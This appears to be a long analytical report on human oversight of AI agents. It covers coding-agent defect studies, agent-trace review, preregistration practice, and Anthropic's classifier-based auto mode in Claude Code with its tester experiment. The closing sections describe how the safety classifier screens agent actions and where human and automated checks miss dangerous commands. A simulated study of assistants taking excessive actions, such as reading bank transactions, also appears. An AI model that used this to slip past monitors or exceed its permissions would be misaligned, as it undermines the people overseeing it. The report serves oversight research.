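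## Programmers checking the work of a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that takes an instruction, edits the files itself and returns finished code. The programmer has to decide what to check, how to check it and when to stop, whereas most of the experiments so far asked people to accept or reject a single answer. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded how 36 people did this. Most of them rated their Python skills as intermediate.

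### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

Each participant completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. To finish a task, participants needed the code to pass automatic checks that they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

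Every round contained three kinds of task in varying order:

- In one, the agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- In another, it had a silent defect, so it was wrong but still passed.
- In the third, it failed visibly. The checks rejected it, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Code that passed at the first attempt was therefore as likely to be wrong as right, though participants didn't know this.

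Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. *Perceived oversight* is participants' own rating, from 1 to 5, of how thoroughly they had checked and how confident they were that the code met every requirement. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements, running tests and questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* is whether they resolved the silent defect. This measure depends on programming skill as well as vigilance, because someone who spots the defect but can't repair it counts as having failed. It also covers only defective code, and the paper doesn't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right.

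Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Between the rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions. One participant, who had failed a task they thought had gone well, said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The improvement may come partly from practice and partly from learning that the tasks contained hidden defects. The first-round figure better indicates how people perform without that knowledge.

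No group wrote the code without the agent, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made themselves.

### Tests that can expose a defect

In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The silent defect was that the agent's code also ignored refunds. The invented amounts below show which tests could have revealed it.

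| Test | Correct code | Defective code |
|---|---|---|
| Charges of $30 and $20 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $30 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $30 | $30 |
| A charge of $30 and a refund of $30 | $0 | $30 |

Only the third test helps show whether the code is right, because it is the only one where the two versions give different totals. If the code is equally likely to be right or wrong before the first test, it is still equally likely afterward, however often the programmer runs the test. Rerunning the example supplied with the task is just as uninformative if that example contains no refund. Choosing the second test takes more thought, since it covers a real requirement, but the two versions don't differ on that requirement.

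Participants resolved this defect in nine of 12 attempts, more than any other. They succeeded in only one of 12 attempts when the task was to merge overlapping classes in a timetable. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, and finding the mistake required a test in which one class started exactly when another ended. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

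### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
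| Recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks (92%), participants did something beyond the required checks. Their oversight would have looked excellent in a study that only counted whether people checked, but they recognised 31% of the defects in the first round and 54% in the second. The share of tasks with extra checks was almost the same in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checking.

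Requiring everyone to run an extra test would have changed what happened in only six tasks. In the 23 tasks with generic checks, people needed help working out what to test. In the five cases of unrecognised evidence, people were like the operators in the life-support simulation who opened every relevant reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

Sorting behaviour into these stages takes judgement. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the data on participants' messages and tests, the two researchers agreed 75% of the time.

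Researchers can also look for checking in logs of real work. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) includes a scheme for coding what developers write to an agent in real sessions. The codes range from implicit trust to demanding tests and comparing results with what the developer expected. Using logs avoids the artificial setting of a laboratory, but a developer who silently reads every line may look as trusting as one who reads nothing. The messages alone also don't show which defects the developer missed.

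### Confidence and time

Participants were usually confident when they failed to resolve a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where this happened (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But they gave these ratings after finishing the task, so the higher ratings may partly reflect the fact that they had found and fixed the defect.

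The same problem affects time on task. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. These times include repairs, so they don't establish that people who check for longer catch more defects. Suppose two programmers each check the billing code for five minutes, and one finds the error and spends another five minutes correcting and retesting it. That programmer's time is ten minutes and the other's is five, although they spent equally long checking.

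Spending longer may still help people find defects. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare how long people checked before anyone had found anything. They could estimate this from time-stamped logs. Differences between tasks are another reason for caution. The billing task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time (6.1 minutes), while the timetable task had the lowest success rate and averaged 8.7 minutes.

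Participants also spent 62% of the time not typing when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when they missed one. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that these pauses may reflect reading and reasoning. Participants may have spent some of them waiting for the agent to make a repair.

### Gaze and heart measurements

Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their heart activity and breathing. Eye-tracking studies usually count *fixations*, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and *saccades*, the quick jumps between spots.

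Across all participants, people made fewer fixations per minute on tasks where they resolved the defect than on tasks where they missed it (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the one they resolved. The overall pattern therefore came from differences between people, and a warning system based on it would monitor an individual for a rise in fixations instead of a drop. None of the watch's measurements reliably distinguished resolved defects from missed ones, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. Averages over a whole task may also hide brief lapses.

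In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by an invented AI tool, and varied the labels so that the same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex code, though this doesn't show that they found more errors. Their saccades (jumps of the eye between fixations) were about as long as on unlabelled code. Khojah and colleagues interpret this as no change in thoroughness, since closer reading usually involves shorter jumps.

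The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found them, and told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Participants may have spent the extra time on useful checking or on puzzling over the same lines. The labels also included the instruction supposedly given to the AI, and 14 participants used it in their review, so some of the extra time may have been spent comparing the code with the instruction.

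### Whether a visible failure restores vigilance

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more vigilant, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A test that allowed for each person contributing more than one task gave *p* = 0.046.

The second group had only six people. In this experiment, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so one or two extra beginners could have noticeably lowered the group's result. The silent defect was also always the last task of the round for these six, so tiredness or impatience could explain some of the misses.

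The two groups also faced different sets of defects, and only two of the six tasks appeared in both. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each task's average success rate and still found a difference (*p* = 0.020), but each average comes from only 11 or 12 attempts.

The effect appeared only after the researchers divided the data. Overall, participants resolved 40% of the silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round and 39% of those that came before one. Even in the second group, participants had sometimes already seen a failure, because half of the tasks must have come from the second round. The researchers also examined 21 keyboard and mouse measures, along with gaze, heart and breathing data. With that many comparisons, a few p-values just below 0.05 are likely by chance.

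The counts are slightly inconsistent, since 12 and one make 13 successes, but 40% of 35 is 14. The *p*-value of 0.023 that the paper reports for a simpler test matches 13 successes out of 24 rather than 12. The missing success therefore probably belongs to the group that had just seen a failure, which would slightly strengthen the claim.

Dissanayake and colleagues say they expected the strongest effect immediately after a visible failure, but they don't mention preregistering the study, so readers can't confirm that they planned this comparison. They also based their definitions of the three kinds of oversight partly on what they saw in the data. They call the result suggestive, which is fair. A stronger test would randomly vary the number of correct tasks after a failure and use the same silent defects in every position.

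### Finding errors in a record of what an agent did

Many agents produce a *trace*, a record of their steps and the reasons for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors in the traces of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

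In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared summaries of the trace. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes it easier to see that the overall plan is sensible than to find a mistake in one of its steps.

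The third study tested a new interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts of detected errors below are inferred from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
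| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface did not help people detect more errors. Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected two fewer right answers. With the original display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer, which could have prompted them to look again. That difference disappeared with the new interface. The green ticks beside the requirements may have caused this, because they appeared whenever the trace listed a requirement as met, even if the trace was wrong. However, the samples are tiny, and most of the confidence intervals include no effect.

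This study has some advantages over the coding experiment. The errors were the agent's own, the questions had no automatic tests to fall back on, and the right answers made it possible to count false alarms. Timing also ended when participants gave their verdict, so it excluded repairs. People who missed errors took about as long as those who found them (252 seconds with the original display and 234 with the new one). This supports the suspicion that repairs explain much of the five-minute gap in the coding experiment, although this study's soft limit of five minutes per task probably narrowed the differences.

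### How developers oversee agents at work

Both laboratory studies started after the agent had produced something to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that much of their oversight happened before that point. Some set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also planned with the agent and broke the work into small pieces to test separately. An experiment with fixed tasks can't measure how many errors these steps prevent.

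Developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. For production software, they mostly gave it small tasks that took no more than about a minute, so they had little need to. Most of their checking came afterwards, except where approval prompts or other controls stopped the agent along the way. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that developers used in these reviews:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
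- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

Relying on passing tests can fail, as it did in the coding experiment, where every silent defect passed the required checks. It could still be a reasonable policy at work, where the tests may be much better. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if the tests captured everything the designer wanted. People would then have to check the tests instead, and someone would still have to notice that the billing tests don't include a refund.

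How closely programmers check an agent's work also depends on the stakes. One developer said he read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A laboratory task can't easily reproduce the choice of how much to check. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more effort, so participants may have missed some defects because they put in less effort than they would at work.

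The interviews have their own limits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all were regular users of coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the shortcuts may be riskier with agents that work for hours on larger tasks. Most importantly, developers can only describe the errors they noticed. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said he had reviewed every line and they "looked legit". We can't tell from the interview whether the code was correct.

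## Registration before data collection and review by outsiders

Preregistration gives readers a dated plan, so they can distinguish the results researchers set out to test from those they came across later. If Dissanayake and colleagues had preregistered their study, readers could tell whether the team had planned to look for extra vigilance after a visible failure.

An experiment on automation bias gives researchers many chances to find an effect, because they can measure wrong final answers, switched answers, checks, time spent or confidence. If the AI made no difference and they tested five unrelated measures, there would be a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one reached *p* < 0.05. Real measures are correlated, which lowers that chance, but researchers can also vary which people and cases they count, which raises it.

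McKenzie (2025), in *Pre-registration and trial design*, distinguishes preregistration, where researchers state what they will do before they see the data, from a pre-analysis plan, which specifies the analysis very precisely. A registered report adds peer review of the plan. A study described as preregistered may have had neither a pre-analysis plan nor peer review of its plan.

### Two entries in a public registry

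The American Economic Association (AEA) maintains a registry of randomised trials in the social sciences. Two entries from 2026 concern AI advice. Kjetil Rønning filed *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) for a trial at the University of Stavanger. The other entry is Cao's *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (2026).

| | Rønning | Cao |
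|---|---|---|
| Registered | 23 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
| Study began | 26 June | 11 August |
| Entry became public | 29 June | 20 August |
| Planned sample | at least 200 people with leadership experience | about 600 people, eight tasks each |
| Primary outcome | movement towards the AI's answer in the last case | whether each answer is correct |
| Hidden at first | that the last piece of advice is misleading | design details, analysis plan, locations (still hidden) |

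Rønning tested whether good advice makes people more likely to follow bad advice later. Participants decided three business cases. In the first two, the treatment group answered, saw helpful advice and could revise, while the control group answered without advice. In the third, both groups answered and then saw the same misleading advice. The advice recommended spending another $10 million to launch a product because the company had already spent $90 million on it, although forecasts predicted an overall loss.

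The entry defines the primary outcome as the score for a person's final answer minus the score for their first. The three possible answers score 0, 1 and 2, with 2 for the AI's recommendation. People who chose the AI's option from the start can't move towards it, but Rønning keeps them in the analysis. The earlier advice may have influenced their first answer, so dropping them could leave two groups that differ in more than the treatment.

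Recruitment was slow. By the original closing date Rønning had 94 eligible participants, so he extended data collection by 17 days, recorded the change and finished with 102. The plan ruled out using interim results to decide when to stop, but it contained no power calculation. By a standard calculation, a trial with 200 people would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Because of the shortfall, the difference had to be about 0.55 for the same chance of detection.

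Cao randomly varies the difficulty of each task and whether the AI's recommendation is right. The public can see both outcomes (accuracy and confidence) but not how many recommendations are wrong or whether people answer before they see the AI's recommendation. The registration's field for the smallest effect the study could detect is blank.

Hiding details of a registered plan can keep participants from discovering them. Unlike the physicians in the first ChatGPT trial, Rønning's participants could not have learned about the misleading advice from the registry's public fields. But outsiders can't judge a hidden plan until the researchers release it, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *AEA RCT Registry* describes only an automated email reminding them to do so.

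Rønning registered three days before starting. Cao registered on the starting date, so the dates alone don't show whether the first participant took part before or after registration. Recruitment was planned to continue until November, so one day's data could hardly matter. Both entries became public after the studies began, but this matters little because the registry keeps the original submission date.

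Later edits to a registration deserve more attention. The current version of Rønning's entry is the third, dated 6 November, two months after data collection ended. The AEA RCT Registry keeps every version, according to its *FAQs*, so a reader can open the first to see what he committed to in June. To check whether an uploaded analysis plan has changed, the reader has to download both versions and compare them.

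### What the registry's reviewers check

Under the AEA RCT Registry's *Registration Guidelines*, reviewers check that an entry is clear, properly filled in and consistent in its dates and sample sizes. They don't assess the quality or ethics of the research. Researchers must give details of any ethics approval, but they don't have to provide an analysis plan or a power calculation, so an entry can pass review with the power calculation left blank.

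The AEA RCT Registry invites entries for past studies as well as new ones, so a registration number in a paper doesn't prove that researchers registered the study before it began. An orange clock icon marks trials that researchers registered before the intervention began. The registry excludes clinical trials and warns that medical journals won't accept it in place of a clinical registry.

### What a plan has to fix

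A plan for an automation-bias experiment should settle at least these points:

- Seeded errors: how many there are, which cases contain them and when they begin.
- Primary outcome and denominator: which decisions count, since this choice alone changed the public's error rate in the aircraft experiment almost fourfold.
- Exclusions: who drops out of the analysis, and whether the AI's advice could have affected that.
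- The AI: its exact version, its settings and the full text of the prompts.
- Sample size: the number of people as well as the number of decisions, and a rule for when to stop.
- Analysis: the statistical model, the threshold, and which comparisons test a hypothesis rather than explore.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models anchor on a number they have seen, varying the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse, so she wants researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried before choosing one. Her template is for experiments on AI systems, but this disclosure would also be useful when a team prompts a model to write advice for human participants, since trying another prompt costs only pennies in either case.

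When people work with a live AI, researchers also need to save what the AI told each person. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial that will do this. The researchers will also lock each person's own review of a manuscript before showing them the AI's feedback, so that they can tell which problems the person had already noticed.

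Researchers can still make poor choices when they register a plan before collecting data. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a registered report by Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, describes a planned experiment with at least 550 programmers. They write code for three tasks, see an AI's code for each and can revise their own. For half of them, the AI's code for the second task fails because it refers to data columns that don't exist. The plan is detailed, but I would question two of its exclusions.

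After the last task, participants must say which task the AI performed worst on, and the researchers exclude anyone who gets it wrong. Participants see the AI's score each time, so most should know. But those who don't are probably among the most likely to have followed the bad code, and excluding them would make people look more careful than they are. In the group that gets only good code, the question may have no right answer. The plan also excludes very slow participants, who may include the most thorough checkers. Rønning handles a similar memory question better, by keeping everyone in the main analysis and then repeating it without those who failed.

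The outcome is a version of the weight of advice calculated from the similarity between pieces of code, so it measures the size of a change but not its direction. A programmer who noticed the fault and rewrote her code in her own way would count as having taken advice.

### Forty decisions from each of 27 readers

After their ten opening cases, Dratsch and colleagues' 27 radiologists each rated 40 mammograms, which makes 1,080 decisions. They are not 1,080 independent pieces of evidence, because a radiologist who is careless on one image tends to be careless on the next. If *N* people make *m* decisions each, the effective number of independent decisions is

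*Nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. The table shows the result for 27 readers who are right half of the time.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of decisions | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,080 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.05 | 366 | ±5.1 points |
| 0.1 | 220 | ±6.6 points |
| 0.2 | 123 | ±8.8 points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the margin of error. If a researcher ignores the correlation when comparing experienced readers with novices, and experience in fact makes no difference, the test would give a false positive about 38% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

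Adding more images per reader would help little. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the images per reader to 80 raises the effective sample size from 220 to 243, whereas doubling the number of readers raises it to 441.

Comparing the same readers on right and wrong advice is safer, because each reader's general skill cancels out. But the analysis still has to allow for differences between images and for some readers being more easily misled than others. All 27 radiologists saw the same 12 wrong suggestions, so recruiting more radiologists wouldn't show whether 12 other errors would mislead people as often. A mixed-effects model is a regression that can account for lasting differences both between people and between cases.

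Cao answers "No" to the registry's question about whether the treatment is clustered. That is correct, because the study randomises tasks within each person, but the eight answers from one person are still correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, the planned 4,800 answers would give about as precise an estimate of overall accuracy as 2,800 independent answers.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

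Most preregistered studies change something. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) collects audits from five fields, and on average about three-quarters of studies had at least one deviation. The estimates for psychology alone run from 59% to 93%. There seems to be no comparable audit of experiments on people using AI, but several recent papers list their own deviations:

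- *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) followed ten biologists. The registration mentioned significance tests without naming them, and the researchers chose the tests after collecting the data. They label the results exploratory.
- *Safety Nudges* (2026) included 45 participants instead of about 30, and dropped analyses of conversation length because the timestamps were unreliable.
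- *Confirmation bias* (2025), on people checking an AI's answers, changed the payment scheme between two waves of recruitment and added an unregistered group that worked without assistance.

A larger sample is usually harmless. But if researchers test their results at 30 participants, find no significant effect and test again at 45, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%. There is no sign that the *Safety Nudges* team did this, but a registered stopping rule would remove the doubt.

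Registering a plan before analysis is a weaker assurance than registering it before data collection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments with plans registered "before any analyses were conducted", though the researchers may also have registered them before collecting data. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check code, is a more serious case. Its researchers registered one analysis a day after computing the result, in a document that claimed the opposite. To their credit, they disclosed this themselves, and they have withdrawn the document.

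Many teams don't register their studies. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) acknowledges that it wasn't preregistered. It shares its data and code, which let others redo the analysis but don't show which analyses came first. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues don't require preregistration. A junior researcher interviewed for *Embracing Transparency* (2024) described it as uncommon in human-computer interaction research.

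### What each kind of outside review can catch

| Review | Timing | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | before the study | undue risk, poor consent, no debriefing | weak statistics |
| Registered report | before data collection, then again after | missing comparison groups, poor outcome measures | the delay it causes |
| Journal review | after the results | overstated conclusions, undisclosed deviations | studies nobody submitted |
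| Independent reanalysis | after data sharing | coding errors, fragile results | flaws in the design |
| Outside review of a company's study | depends on access | any of these | whatever the company withholds |

An ethics committee is the reviewer most concerned with planted errors. Rønning's university board approved his study before he registered it, and he told participants afterwards that the last piece of advice was deliberately misleading. Some studies go through two ethics reviews. Both the UK AI Security Institute and an Oxford committee approved the trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025).

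In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan while the researchers can still change it. In the usual sequence, described in TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines*, a journal that approves the plan accepts the paper in principle, and the researchers carry out the study as agreed. The journal then publishes the paper whatever the results, provided that it passes quality checks and the researchers' interpretation is sensible. This protects null results, which are especially useful here because a finding that people don't over-rely on a system could spare them a needless safeguard. The Journal of Consumer Research's *JCR Registered Report Guidelines* (2026) suggest designs that are likely to be informative, such as those that can estimate an important effect precisely.

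The information-systems journal BISE accepted Leffrang and colleagues' plan in January 2025, before data collection, according to its *Registered Reports* page. The doubtful exclusions suggest that such review reduces design problems but does not eliminate them.

Ordinary journal reviewers see the results first, and they can catch departures from the registered plan only if they read it. *RegCheck* (2026) is a tool for comparing a paper with its plan.

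Reanalysis often finds mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original study's conclusion, but only 34% came close to its numerical estimate. It also cites a finding that about a quarter of articles in fields that require shared data and code contain non-trivial coding errors. With Dissanayake and colleagues' data, an outsider could quickly clear up the inconsistency in their counts.

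Some researchers now use an AI as the reviewer. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked every report, and the main study went through 21 rounds of review. The reviews found a wrongly excluded case, which changed a result from 9 of 31 to 9 of 32, and a count of 71 that should have been 67. These corrections are useful, but the researchers choose what an AI reviewer sees, so it can't replace an outsider.

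Outsiders also have trouble getting access to companies' studies. A company that tests its own product can run several studies and publish only the most flattering one, and readers couldn't detect the others from the published data, however carefully they checked it. *Principles and Guidelines* distinguishes between disclosing what researchers did, sharing the materials, having an independent party verify them, and repeating the work. Company reports often do only the first. To verify the work, outsiders need the raw logs, the code and a list of every related study. If the logs can't be published because they contain customers' private data, reviewers could work on the company's own systems and publish a statement of what they were and weren't allowed to see.

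### Reporting guidelines

Medical researchers have checklists for describing trials of AI. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, including the system's intended use, its input data and the plan for handling updates. CONSORT-AI covers the report of the finished trial. It adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist, including the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. DECIDE-AI covers early evaluations of systems that support clinical decisions.

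These checklists help readers see what a report has left out, but a badly designed trial can satisfy them. They are also specific to medicine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that AI evaluation has no reporting or design standards of its own for studies of how much AI helps people, and refers researchers to the general versions of SPIRIT and CONSORT. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes 33 guidelines to fill the gap. One sets a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. Under that threshold, the visible-failure result (*p* = 0.046) would be only suggestive. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

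### Participants who use their own AI

Online participants can consult a chatbot in another window. Suppose people working alone get 60% of answers right and people with an assistant get 75%. If a fifth of the group meant to work alone secretly use a similar assistant, that group scores 63%, and the measured benefit shrinks from 15 points to 12.

In an experiment with planted errors, outside help makes participants seem less likely to follow wrong answers. If 40% of participants would follow a wrong answer on their own, but a quarter of those people instead ask a second AI and follow its correct answer, the rate falls to 30%. Consulting a second AI is a form of verification, so 30% may be realistic for an office where employees can do the same, but 40% is the better estimate for an office that forbids outside tools.

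*Confirmation bias* told participants not to use generative AI, but they could ignore the instruction. Leffrang and colleagues' plan pays a bonus for working code, which gives programmers at home a reason to seek help. Researchers can record pasted text and time spent in other windows, though neither record would show that someone used a second device. They should decide how to handle suspected cases before collecting data, because otherwise they could exclude people until the result looked right.

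### Models that go out of date

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and they estimate that it is growing by about four points a year.

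The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave the date of testing, and the audit had to estimate it for the rest. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful teams that also choose newer models.

How much it matters that an experiment used an old model depends on what the experiment measures. A comparison of doctors with and without GPT-4 is weak evidence of how doctors would do with a much better model. Agarwal and colleagues' best division of work also changed sharply when they substituted a newer model. Rønning's results should stay relevant longer, since he wrote the advice himself instead of using a live model. But people's expectations of AI also change, and someone who has since used a more reliable system may follow the same bad advice more readily.

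### Whether registration is too rigid

Some researchers think preregistration suits drug trials better than studies of a technology that changes every few months. A company may withdraw the model halfway through a study, or users may start making a kind of mistake nobody foresaw. The team can then either follow its plan and answer an outdated question, or abandon the plan and seem to have registered for nothing.

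Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding, because registries allow amendments and date them. One researcher interviewed for *Embracing Transparency* believed that nobody can alter a method after registering it. Registering doesn't take long either. Rønning's ethics approval, registration and first day of data collection all fell within 12 days.

*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* raises a harder objection. A 5% error rate describes what would happen if researchers repeated the same procedure many times. If they would have changed the procedure whenever the data seemed to call for it, the true rate is unknown, even if they ended up changing nothing. Advocates who call preregistration "a plan, not a prison" allow such changes, so they give up the guaranteed error rate that made preregistration attractive.

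The objection is sound for changes that researchers improvise after seeing results, but it is much weaker against rules they write down beforehand, because those rules are part of the procedure. A team could register a plan to switch to a named successor if the company withdraws the model, and to analyse the two periods separately. It could also explore freely with the first 100 participants, then register a precise test for the next 300. If the team makes an unforeseen change, it can report the result with and without the change, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on it.

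A full registered report is harder to use with an AI product that changes quickly, because peer review of the plan can take longer than the model stays current. It makes most sense for experiments with fixed, prewritten advice, where a delay of several months does little harm.

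## Replacing human approval with an automated check in a coding tool

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed how actions are approved by default in Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask the user for approval before most of these actions. New sessions now start by default in *auto mode*, in which a second AI model reviews the actions instead. Anthropic cited an experiment on people as part of the evidence for the change.

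### From prompts to auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that an administrator had to approve it first. According to Techzine's *Claude Code gets auto mode to reduce interruptions*, Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from 25 March, explains how the system handled an action:

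1. Reading and searching files needed no approval. Neither did edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those later in the version history.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, went to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. It saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't talk it into a bad decision.
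3. The classifier first made a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flagged the action, it reasoned at more length before deciding.
4. After a block, the agent looked for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turned to the user.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced that it was extending the change to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in default for terminal sessions in newer versions. Users can still switch back to manual approval.

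### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

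The testers denied 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers denied. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
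| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap of 75 percentage points has a margin of error of about three points, so chance doesn't explain it.

The table also shows that the testers were little help where the check failed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have denied about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they denied six. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both, which made the testers less useful as a second reviewer.

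### Requiring both approvals

If a command ran only when both the tester and the check approved it, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), six more than the check alone. This assumes that people behave the same way when they know a check is running.

Users who know that a model screens every command may stop reading the prompts, much as students in Skitka's flight simulator missed events when their aid stayed silent. The six extra catches would then disappear and the total would return to 937. It couldn't fall further as long as users were unable to override a block. If the check only issued warnings, users who ignored them all would be back at 13.6%.

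People might also become more careful if the check approved the safe commands and passed on only the doubtful ones. They would see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would deserve a refusal. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, provides evidence on this from a preregistered experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for.

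One group judged all 18 actions, and another judged only the ten that a model had referred to them, including all seven excessive ones. The second group approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the first. Yan's other comparisons between groups have margins of error of about 12 points, so this difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that filtering made people stricter. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since people might be happy for an assistant to add $12 of travel insurance.

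### Whether the results carry over to real work

Anthropic's conclusion about real users depends on the testers behaving like them. The testers had little reason to read the prompts, because the project wasn't theirs and they lost nothing by approving a dangerous command. A developer whose customers' data is on the same machine has more reason to read them. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

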